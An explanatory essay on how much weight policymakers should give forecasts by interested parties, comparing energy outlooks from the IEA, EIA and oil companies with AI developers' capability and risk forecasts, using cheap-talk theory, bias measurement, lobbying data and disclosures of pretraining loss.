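# Forecasts by interested parties in technology policy, from energy outlooks to AI

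## Forecasts, projections and scenarios, and how they reach policy

Governments use published views of the future to make long-lived decisions about technology. A regulator considering a new power plant needs an estimate of electricity demand decades ahead, and an agency setting limits on car exhaust needs an estimate of future fuel prices. These estimates often come from interested forecasters, meaning those who gain or lose depending on how others respond to the forecast. Examples include an oil company that publishes an outlook for oil demand and an AI company that predicts how soon its systems will match human experts.

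The companies that know most about the newest AI systems also sell them, and their forecasting record is short. The record in energy is much longer. Public agencies and oil companies have issued energy outlooks for decades, and anyone can compare the old figures with what happened.

### The forecasters

Industrialised countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, to guard against supply interruptions. The Paris-based agency has 32 member countries and looser ties to China, India and others. Its main annual publication is the World Energy Outlook. The newest edition, *World Energy Outlook 2026* (IEA, 2026), came out in November during the UN climate talks in Antalya. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) ranks the series among the most influential yearly accounts of where the energy system is heading.

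The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency inside the Department of Energy. By law, no other federal official approves its data, analyses or forecasts. Congress requires it to report each year on energy supply and consumption. It does so in the Annual Energy Outlook, which is based on a large computer model of American energy markets. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the model's results to 2050 under eleven sets of assumptions.

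Oil companies such as BP publish outlooks for the fuel they sell, and these circulate alongside official ones. IEF (2026), a yearly comparison from the International Energy Forum, sets the scenarios of the IEA and the oil exporters' group OPEC beside outlooks from industry and other agencies.

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They make capability forecasts, about what AI systems will be able to do and when, and risk forecasts, about the harm these systems may cause or when they will become dangerously capable. The incentives can differ because a bold capability forecast may please investors, while a grave risk forecast may alarm customers or bring on regulation.

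### What the words mean

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability and a date. "There is a 70% chance that solar panels will supply a tenth of the country's electricity in 2030" is a forecast. A projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions, whether or not its author expects them to hold. A scenario is one of several projections that an author publishes together, each with its own assumptions.

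*Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (IEA, 2025) uses Japanese cars to show how two scenarios with the same population and economic growth can differ. Japan's efficiency standards aim for new cars that burn about 4 litres per 100 km in 2030. In the Current Policies Scenario, which includes only policies already in force, new cars stay at 4 litres from then on. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which adds firmly developed plans, the standards keep tightening and new cars reach about 3 litres by 2050. The agency's modellers make many such choices, about charging points and power grids as well as laws, and together these lead to large differences in the totals. In the 2025 outlook, world oil demand levels off at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 under Stated Policies and climbs to 113 million by 2050 under Current Policies. A further scenario, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, starts from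 a climate target and works back to the steps that would meet it.

The IEA describes its scenarios as alternatives, "none of which is a forecast". The EIA publishes forecasts for the next two years in its monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook, but the long-range results in its Annual Energy Outlook "are not predictions of what will happen" and depend on the assumptions behind them. The annual outlook's central projection, for decades called the Reference case, assumes that current law does not change.

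Readers use the numbers as forecasts anyway. A company deciding whether to drill, for example, needs one figure for oil demand. It can't derive that figure from two scenarios of 102 and 113 without probabilities, so it picks the one that looks central. In a 2025 podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, the host, Jason Bordoff, asked the IEA's chief energy economist, Tim Gould, which scenario came closer to where the world was heading. Gould declined to choose, having said a little earlier, "We're delegating that choice to the reader".

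Labels also affect whether readers take a projection for a forecast. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines a forecast as a projection that someone has branded "most likely". In April 2026 the EIA renamed its "Reference case" the Counterfactual Baseline, without changing the method, because it said readers had often mistaken it for the agency's preferred or most likely case.

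Professional readers do not distinguish the terms either. The trade magazine New Energy World wrote that the IEA "predicts" a level of warming. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, wrote that the IEA "expects" 113 million barrels a day, a figure that comes only from the Current Policies Scenario. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, a critique of the 2025 outlook by Atkinson, Sieminski and Mills (2026), uses the disputed word "forecasts" in its title.

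### From an outlook to a decision

A projection may pass through several analysts before it reaches an official. *Taylor Energy Center*, an application to Florida's utility regulator for a coal plant, shows a typical chain. Consultants combined electricity demand growth from the EIA's 2005 outlook with another firm's oil and gas prices, then ran a model that meets American electricity demand at the lowest cost within emissions limits. The model produced coal prices, which fed the economic case for the plant. The EIA's caveats about its assumptions are easy to lose in this process, because the regulator sees a coal price and not the demand curve behind it. Reversing course later is costly. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers* (2021) dealt with a plant that was already well under construction when new information raised the question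 of whether to abandon it.

Forecasts reach American climate rules for cars by a shorter route. Tighter standards make cars more expensive to buy and cheaper to run, so their value depends on the price of fuel. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency explained that it had historically taken fuel prices from the Annual Energy Outlook, and that its 2024 vehicle standards relied on the 2023 edition. The same document accompanied the repeal of those standards in February 2026, and in its analysis the assumed oil price determined whether consumers gained or lost. According to Argus Media's *US climate rollback set to raise gasoline prices* (2026), repeal left consumers about $180 billion worse off through 2055 if oil was $91 a barrel in 2050, and $250 billion better off if it was $47.

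The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* records that the EPA based the repeal on a finding that the act gives it no authority to set such standards. The repeal therefore did not depend on a favorable sum, and the figures served the public argument. Oil producers had their own reason to follow that argument, because before the repeal the EIA's reference case projected that fuel demand from cars and light trucks would fall from 8.3 million barrels a day to 4.9 million by 2050.

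AI developers' forecasts reach policy through the safety frameworks they publish. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated these frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Many name a dangerous ability and the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires it, which amounts to a conditional forecast of risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, found that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company's own judgement of which abilities are dangerous becomes part of its legal obligations.

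Developers also have a smaller role in the assessment itself. An independent team wrote it with full discretion over the content and drew on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Random misses and one-sided ones

Checking a forecast starts with resolution, which means using a rule fixed beforehand to decide whether the forecast came true. Even energy forecasts take some care to resolve, because the EIA has revised its historical series and changed how it converts renewable generation into units of heat. Anyone comparing a forecast with the outcome first has to decide which figures to use. A prediction that AI will reach "human level" by 2030 cannot be resolved until someone specifies the test.

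For a forecast with a number in it, the useful measure is the signed error:

signed error = (forecast − outcome) / outcome

In this invented example, two forecasters each predict how many gigawatts of solar power a country will install in each of five years. A plus sign means the forecast was too high, and a minus sign means it was too low.

| Year | Outcome | Forecaster A | Signed error of A | Forecaster B | Signed error of B |
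|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | +10% | 18 | −10% |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | −20% | 20 | −20% |
| 3 | 40 | 44 | +10% | 36 | −10% |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | +20% | 40 | −20% |
| 5 | 80 | 64 | −20% | 64 | −20% |

A and B both miss by 16% on average if the signs of their errors are ignored. With the signs included, A's errors average zero and B's average −16%. B is biased, meaning that its errors keep falling on the same side, whatever the cause. A planner can correct for B's bias by adding something to its next figure, but can do little about A's errors except leave a wide margin. Official reviews have not always made bias easy to see. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the agency's earlier reviews concentrated on absolute percentage differences, which drop the sign.

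Five misses in the same direction do not prove much by themselves. If each miss were equally likely to be high or low, all five would fall on the same side by chance in one series out of sixteen. Successive editions of one outlook are even weaker evidence, because a single surprise such as the 2008 financial crisis throws them all off together. The measure is also lopsided. A forecast of a tenth of the solar growth that occurred scores −90%, while a forecast of ten times that growth scores +900%.

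A run like B's can have several causes. People first suspect deliberate slanting, where the forecaster publishes a number he or she does not believe. Outsiders can rarely show this from the numbers, because that requires evidence of what the forecaster privately thought.

Selective assumptions are harder to identify, because each one may be defensible. The EPA's repeal analysis included a version that counted only the first two and a half years of a car's fuel costs. That choice alone turned a net cost of $180 billion into a net benefit of $790 billion, according to the Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*. The EPA also published the version that showed a net cost, so readers could at least see the assumption's effect.

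Habit and caution lead to unintended one-sided errors. A forecaster who stays close to last year's figure will underestimate any fast-growing technology. Sometimes the caution is deliberate. For example, the IEA acknowledges that its Current Policies Scenario tends to show slower adoption of new technologies than recent years have seen.

A model's structure can also limit which futures its scenarios cover. The EIA's model has to use one of three economic growth paths from S&P Global, which range from 1.2% to 2.2% a year. If AI or anything else pushed growth well above that range, none of the eleven cases would cover it. The EIA plans to extend the model to much higher and lower growth rates.

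Some forecast errors come from rules the forecaster must follow. The EIA's central case assumes that tax credits expire on the date set in law. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar several times, and the EIA names this as one reason it underestimated renewable energy. Assuming no new laws also led it to overestimate how much energy the economy uses per dollar of output, because new laws have generally reduced that figure. These errors are hard to score because they come partly from projecting what would happen if the law didn't change, but a planner who treated the projection as a forecast was still wrong by the full amount.

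All of these causes produce the same run of negative errors, but they call for different responses. Better tracking of laws would fix the last cause but not the first.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike weather forecasts, technology forecasts affect what they predict, because investors and governments act on them. Under the Current Policies Scenario, the world needs new oil projects able to supply about 25 million barrels a day by 2035. If companies believe that scenario and build the projects, the added supply will keep prices lower and give drivers less reason to switch to electric cars. If companies expect oil demand to plateau early and hold back while it keeps rising, prices will climb and push some drivers away from oil. In both cases, acting on the forecast moves the outcome closer to it. Atkinson and colleagues have this influence in mind when they warn that mistaken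 outlooks can lead to misallocated political and financial capital.

AI developers have more direct means of bringing their forecasts about. They have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a bet that computing power will stay important to progress. Capability forecasts help raise that money, which buys computing power that helps make the forecasts come true. A good forecasting record earned this way partly reflects the developers' influence on the outcome.

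Risk forecasts can have the opposite effect and help prevent what they predict. If a company warns that its next model could help amateurs make biological weapons, and governments and companies then add safeguards, such an attack may never happen. Anyone scoring the forecast later cannot easily tell whether it was a false alarm or a warning that worked. Simply counting errors will therefore tend to favor capability forecasts over risk forecasts, regardless of how honest the forecasters were.

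People hold three positions on how much weight policymakers should give AI developers' forecasts. Some would discount them because developers profit when others believe the forecasts. Others would give them great weight because developers see unreleased models and internal results long before anyone else. A third group would weight each forecast by the forecaster's past accuracy and by how easily outsiders can check it, whoever the forecaster is.

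## The case for discounting AI developers' forecasts

Sceptics of AI developers' forecasts start from the suspicion that sellers describe a product in ways that help to sell it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave this suspicion a formal version in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a well-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They worked out how much the listener can learn when the two would prefer different decisions.

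### How interest drains a message

In a simple model, a government must decide how much electricity supply to approve for AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI developer knows how much AI will need. The government doesn't, and thinks every amount equally likely. It wants to approve exactly what AI will need, while the developer would like ten points more as a cushion. The developer can name any figure without penalty, and nobody can check it before the decision. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

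Exact figures aren't credible in this setting. If the government took them at face value, a developer that needed 50 would ask for 60. A government that expected this would subtract ten, so the developer would ask for 70, and so on without end.

A vague message can be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and the government takes "low" to mean anything under 30 and "high" to mean anything above it. The government's best guess is the middle of the range, so it approves 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". A developer that needs exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 points from either answer, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers that need less than 30 do better with "low", and those that need more do better with "high", so none gains by lying. But the government can't tell a true need of 35 from one of 95.

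The messages get coarser as interests diverge. In this example, each range is wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want. A gap of five points allows three messages, with boundaries at about 13 and 47, and a gap of ten allows two. At 25 points or more, the government can learn nothing from any message and does best to ignore the developer. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, in equilibrium, the speaker in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

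In this model, the government knows which way the developer leans, allows for it, and gets the answer right on average. But it loses detail, and a developer whose true figure is extreme also loses, because it can't make the government believe it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when speaker and listener want the same thing, and talk conveys nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. AI companies and governments fall between these extremes, since both would suffer from a disaster but may disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

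The model applies less well when lying carries a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a range, with claims that a speaker can withhold but can't falsify at the other. A benchmark score that outsiders can rerun is close to the second kind. A company's forecast about 2030 is close to cheap talk on the day it is published, because any embarrassment is years away, so the sceptics' argument is strongest for distant forecasts.

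Sceptics can find evidence from real forecasts in transport planning. An article in TR News, the magazine of the US Transportation Research Board, quotes Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, on consultants and planners who "cooked" forecasts to get "numbers which were dramatic enough to gain federal support". A planner who wants a proposed rail line to look busy can assume that downtown jobs will jump or that car ownership will grow slowly, and the computer model will then forecast more passengers without any false arithmetic.

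In *Political Aspects of Forecasting*, Wachs (2009) gave transport forecasters at a US Department of Transportation workshop some notorious examples of projects that cost more than forecast. Planners of Boston's underground highway, the "Big Dig", forecast a cost of $2.6 billion, about 84% below the final $16 billion to $17 billion. The project also finished some ten years late. Wachs picked these cases for effect, and inflation and redesign explain part of such overruns. If forecasts were wrong only because prediction is difficult, they should miss in both directions. But a doctoral thesis, *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, describes thirty years of research in which travel forecasts proved systematically optimistic, for reasons that difficulty can't fully explain.

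### What a developer can gain

Forecasts of high AI capability help a developer raise money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, owner of the AI developer xAI, had raised in June. At the end of the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

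For comparison, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that opposes big money in politics, puts the whole American AI market's revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, above $100 billion in 2026. Buyers of the shares were paying mostly for future earnings, which the sellers were best placed to describe. OpenAI, valued at close to $1 trillion in September, was also moving towards a listing.

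Nobody can say how much of these valuations rests on company leaders' predictions and how much on what customers had already seen the models do. Bold forecasts presumably also help a company recruit, win long contracts and argue for a place in the queue for chips and grid connections, but those gains have no market price. Suppliers also have an interest in bold forecasts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders invoked the arrival of artificial general intelligence in September 2026, as did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips.

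Forecasts of low risk support the case for lighter rules. They may also help in court, since a company that predicted a harm in writing will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. Political spending shows how much companies care about the rules. The two largest networks of AI super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing congressional candidate who had written an AI bill as a New York state legislator.

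One of the networks, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) wrote that such spending aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

Lobbying has also grown. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

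Lobbying spending shows that a company has an interest in the rules, but not which rules it wants. Anthropic, which has asked for more regulation, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

Sceptics argue that a company can gain from forecasting high risks from its own product, partly because such forecasts can lead to rules that weigh more heavily on its rivals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a certification scheme would require, while startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls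 on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese developers of freely downloadable models, who are among Anthropic's competitors.

The other gain is that a product seems very capable if it is dangerous enough to need special laws. On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei published a plan for new legislation, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. A sceptic can read that as an advertisement, but outside cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, even though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

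### Who makes the case now

The most prominent sceptic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. Sacks calls Anthropic's warnings a strategy of regulatory capture. The term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks uses it to mean that large companies get the government to adopt rules that only they, and not smaller companies, can afford to follow.

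Sacks has pressed the charge for more than a year, but it has changed. In October 2025, after a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he objected that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models, but allowed that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. By September his concern was more general, and he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

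Sacks's answer to Amodei's November plan is the most specific version of this case. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. A business that runs many small custom models would pay again for each one. This argument is worth considering whatever Amodei's motives are, because fixed costs favor large firms even when the danger is real. A regulator could respond by exempting small models without deciding whether anyone is sincere. Safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, particularly those that users can download and strip of safeguards.

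The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also discount developers' forecasts, but for a different reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming independent agents. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers drawn to the thesis by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model might have misunderstood it.

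In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study how institutions limit AI's effects. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will set the pace of social change. A new drug, for instance, still has to go through clinical trials. They criticise AI chief executives who predict a century of progress within a few years.

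This discount is narrower than Sacks's and in some ways stronger. A developer may know better than anyone what its next model can do, but it has no inside knowledge of how fast hospitals or courts will change. On this view, a policymaker could accept a company's capability forecast and still reject its forecast of the effects. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share the executives' belief in sudden transformation. Those critics have nothing to sell, so commercial interest can't fully explain the belief.

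### When every forecast fits the theory

The incentives explain too much, because they can account for opposite forecasts. Predicting powerful AI could attract investors, predicting little harm could bring lighter rules, and predicting great harm could bring rules that hurt rivals. Even a modest capability forecast could be explained as a way to keep regulators calm.

Suppose a sceptic thinks that an honest company and one that slants its forecasts each have a 60% chance of issuing a grave warning. Hearing the warning should then not change the sceptic's opinion of the company's honesty. To find evidence of honesty, the sceptic has to identify a forecast that a slanting company would be less likely to make than an honest one.

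This problem also makes the discount harder to apply. In the electricity example, the government could correct for the developer's wishes because it knew which way they would skew the forecast. AI developers have a fairly clear incentive to overstate capabilities to investors, so a reader has some reason to adjust those forecasts down. They have incentives both to overstate and to understate risks, so a reader can't adjust a risk forecast in either direction and can only put less confidence in it. Public statements also reach several audiences. A company that tells investors its models will soon outdo human experts has told regulators the same thing, so the boast carries some risk for the company.

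One way to separate slant from sincerity could be to check whether forecasts follow commercial position. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounted that in July 2026 Amodei called for controls one day and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as a safeguard the next. Under the interest theory, one would expect companies with different strategies to send opposite messages, although people with different beliefs might also choose different strategies.

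OpenAI's warnings are harder to take at face value. According to Campaign Legal Center, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were among the donors, including companies and investors, who together gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. On November 30, Altman and Brockman published a memo supporting shared limits on superintelligence.

Another kind of evidence is whether a company makes sacrifices to act on what it says. Sacks proposed this test in September, when he argued that the labs didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei's November essay disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. A company that was only bluffing would have no reason to do that. Six weeks is short, however, and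 the company had just completed a record share sale after months of public warnings, so the warnings can't have hurt it much with investors. Refusing to slow down unilaterally doesn't prove insincerity either, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer, which is the reason Amodei gives for wanting a law.

Statements that hurt the speaker's employer should count for more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation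 was "orchestrated". It could have been, but if loyal staff and departing critics both count as proof of a political ploy, nothing an employee does could count against it.

The charge of self-interest also applies to the people who make it. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the administration, describes Sacks as an investor with extensive AI holdings. If a stake in AI is enough to dismiss Amodei's warnings, the same reasoning applies to Sacks's reassurance.

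The best test would compare what companies say in public with what they believe in private, as researchers have done using oil companies' internal papers. Little such evidence is available for AI. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their strongest internal models, and that Amodei confirmed some of this account. These private fears seem to match the public ones. After years of listening to companies, Albergotti (2025) similarly judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking".

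A sceptic can accept that AI developers are sincere and still discount their forecasts. People who already expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely than others to found or join an AI company, and colleagues who share the belief will seldom talk them out of it. Their forecasts could therefore run too high on both capability and risk. Internal documents would show only that they believed what they said, so detecting this bias requires comparing the forecasts with what happened.

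## The case for giving AI developers' forecasts great weight

A biased forecaster can still be the best one available. In the electricity example, the government can learn from the developer only whether the need is "low" or "high". If the government ignored the developer and approved 50 every time, its typical error (the root-mean-square error) would be about 29 points. Acting on "low" or "high" reduces it to about 18. People who would give AI developers' forecasts great weight think the same holds for AI. They accept that the developers are biased, but think the bias is small compared with everyone else's ignorance.

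### What developers see first

Developers work with their models for months before the public does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Forecasts based on public models therefore rely on old evidence.

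On November 22, 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a rare look at newer evidence when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post contained the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text it hasn't seen. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, before the developer trains it to follow instructions or solve problems.

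Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the test text is "I really like chocolate", the model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities across every fragment in the test text. A loss of 0.99 therefore means that the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37%, since e to the power −0.99 is 0.37. The table converts the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) to probabilities.

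| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Two days later METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, analysed the record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models by date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

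Before November, outsiders had little chance of seeing how OpenAI's pretraining was progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. An outsider who guessed that pretraining was stuck would have been roughly right until late 2025 and badly wrong within months. OpenAI's researchers could see the change as it happened.

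According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a developer can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published his own company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. The developer has this forecast while the model still has months of further training and testing ahead.

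Pachocki forecast that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He also expected new abilities to appear once loss reached 0.68 to 0.70, a range that a lab at 0.76 would reach in about five or six months if the recent rate holds. But he admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). From private data, he could estimate roughly when to expect a change, but he could tell very little about what it would be.

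The figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend is an artefact of the measurement. Newer models train on more code, for example, which could improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this with 19 models whose weights anyone can download, and got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. That weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI's models may behave differently.

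Ivanov's analysis also suggests that loss measures only part of progress. Among models with the same loss, newer ones were still more capable, with ability rising about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall. The progress that loss doesn't measure came largely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

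It is harder to tell why loss started falling faster. In *gw's Shortform*, on the web forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If that is the whole explanation, the faster decline is a one-off, and a forecast that extends it into 2027 will predict too much progress. If AI systems are now finding the improvements, the faster decline could continue. Outsiders have to guess between these explanations from release dates and interviews, while OpenAI's researchers know what they changed in each model. So even after an unusually generous disclosure, the company's staff are better placed than outsiders to forecast from the data.

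METR ran into the same limit at Anthropic, despite far better access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the remaining conclusions, which were that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that by now this speedup was probably mostly due to AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that last judgement.

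Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, tried to work out what a doubling in the pace of progress implies for individual researchers. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and people, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, the boost to people's work must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but it gives some support to the staff's figure, which might otherwise sound like boasting.

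### Statements that cost the speaker something

Private information is useful to a policymaker only if the people who hold it report it honestly. A warning can help a sceptic tell honest companies from those that slant their reports if issuing it harms the company, but not if both kinds of company would issue it equally often.

Suppose there are 200 imaginary companies, half honest and half slanting their forecasts, and that issuing a warning means postponing a profitable product. Perhaps 30 of the honest companies would still issue it, because they want to prevent the harm, and only 3 of the slanting ones would. A listener who hears a warning should then be 91% confident that it is honest (30 out of 33). Fewer companies issue warnings than would if warnings cost nothing, but each warning is more believable. This holds only if the cost deters slanting companies more than honest ones, because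 a cost that both would readily pay doesn't help the listener tell them apart.

OpenAI published its loss record even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. OpenAI can't take them back if nobody else agrees to limits. A steep curve is also good publicity for a company preparing to sell shares, but the record included the flat years, which a publicist would have left out.

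OpenAI also claims to have paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. The company's leaders wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the pause set OpenAI back as much as they say, it is better evidence of their fears than any essay, but outsiders have only the company's word for the size of the setback.

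In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many AI employees own shares in their employers, and a slowdown could lower the value of those shares. The signatories also risked annoying their managers, although signing in such a large group gave them some protection. That risk looked smaller by September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of rival companies, including Altman, backed the call.

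Sceptics reply that asking for rules requires much less sacrifice than it appears to. A chief executive who says "we should all slow down" gives up nothing until a law passes, and perhaps little then, because a company that is ahead when everyone slows down stays ahead. The details of a rule can also benefit the company that proposes it. Pachocki suggested common limits based partly on loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per fragment. A limit that ignored this difference would therefore seem to stop Anthropic first.

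Pachocki did say that the limits should use other measurements too, and nothing suggests that he chose loss to trap a rival. Kaplan argued separately that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to push harder on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for good answers and has alignment problems of its own. A regulator could use these objections to write a better rule. But the sceptics are right that a call for a rule that binds everyone is generally weak evidence of sincerity, and that a sacrifice made alone is stronger evidence. The employees' letter falls between the two, since the signatories stood to lose money from a slowdown but gave up none by signing.

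### Executives, staff, former staff and documents

Within an AI company, executives see the most, including unreleased results from every team and the plans for the next model. They also gain the most from a rising share price, so their vague remarks about the future deserve the most skepticism and specific figures they would rather have kept secret deserve the least.

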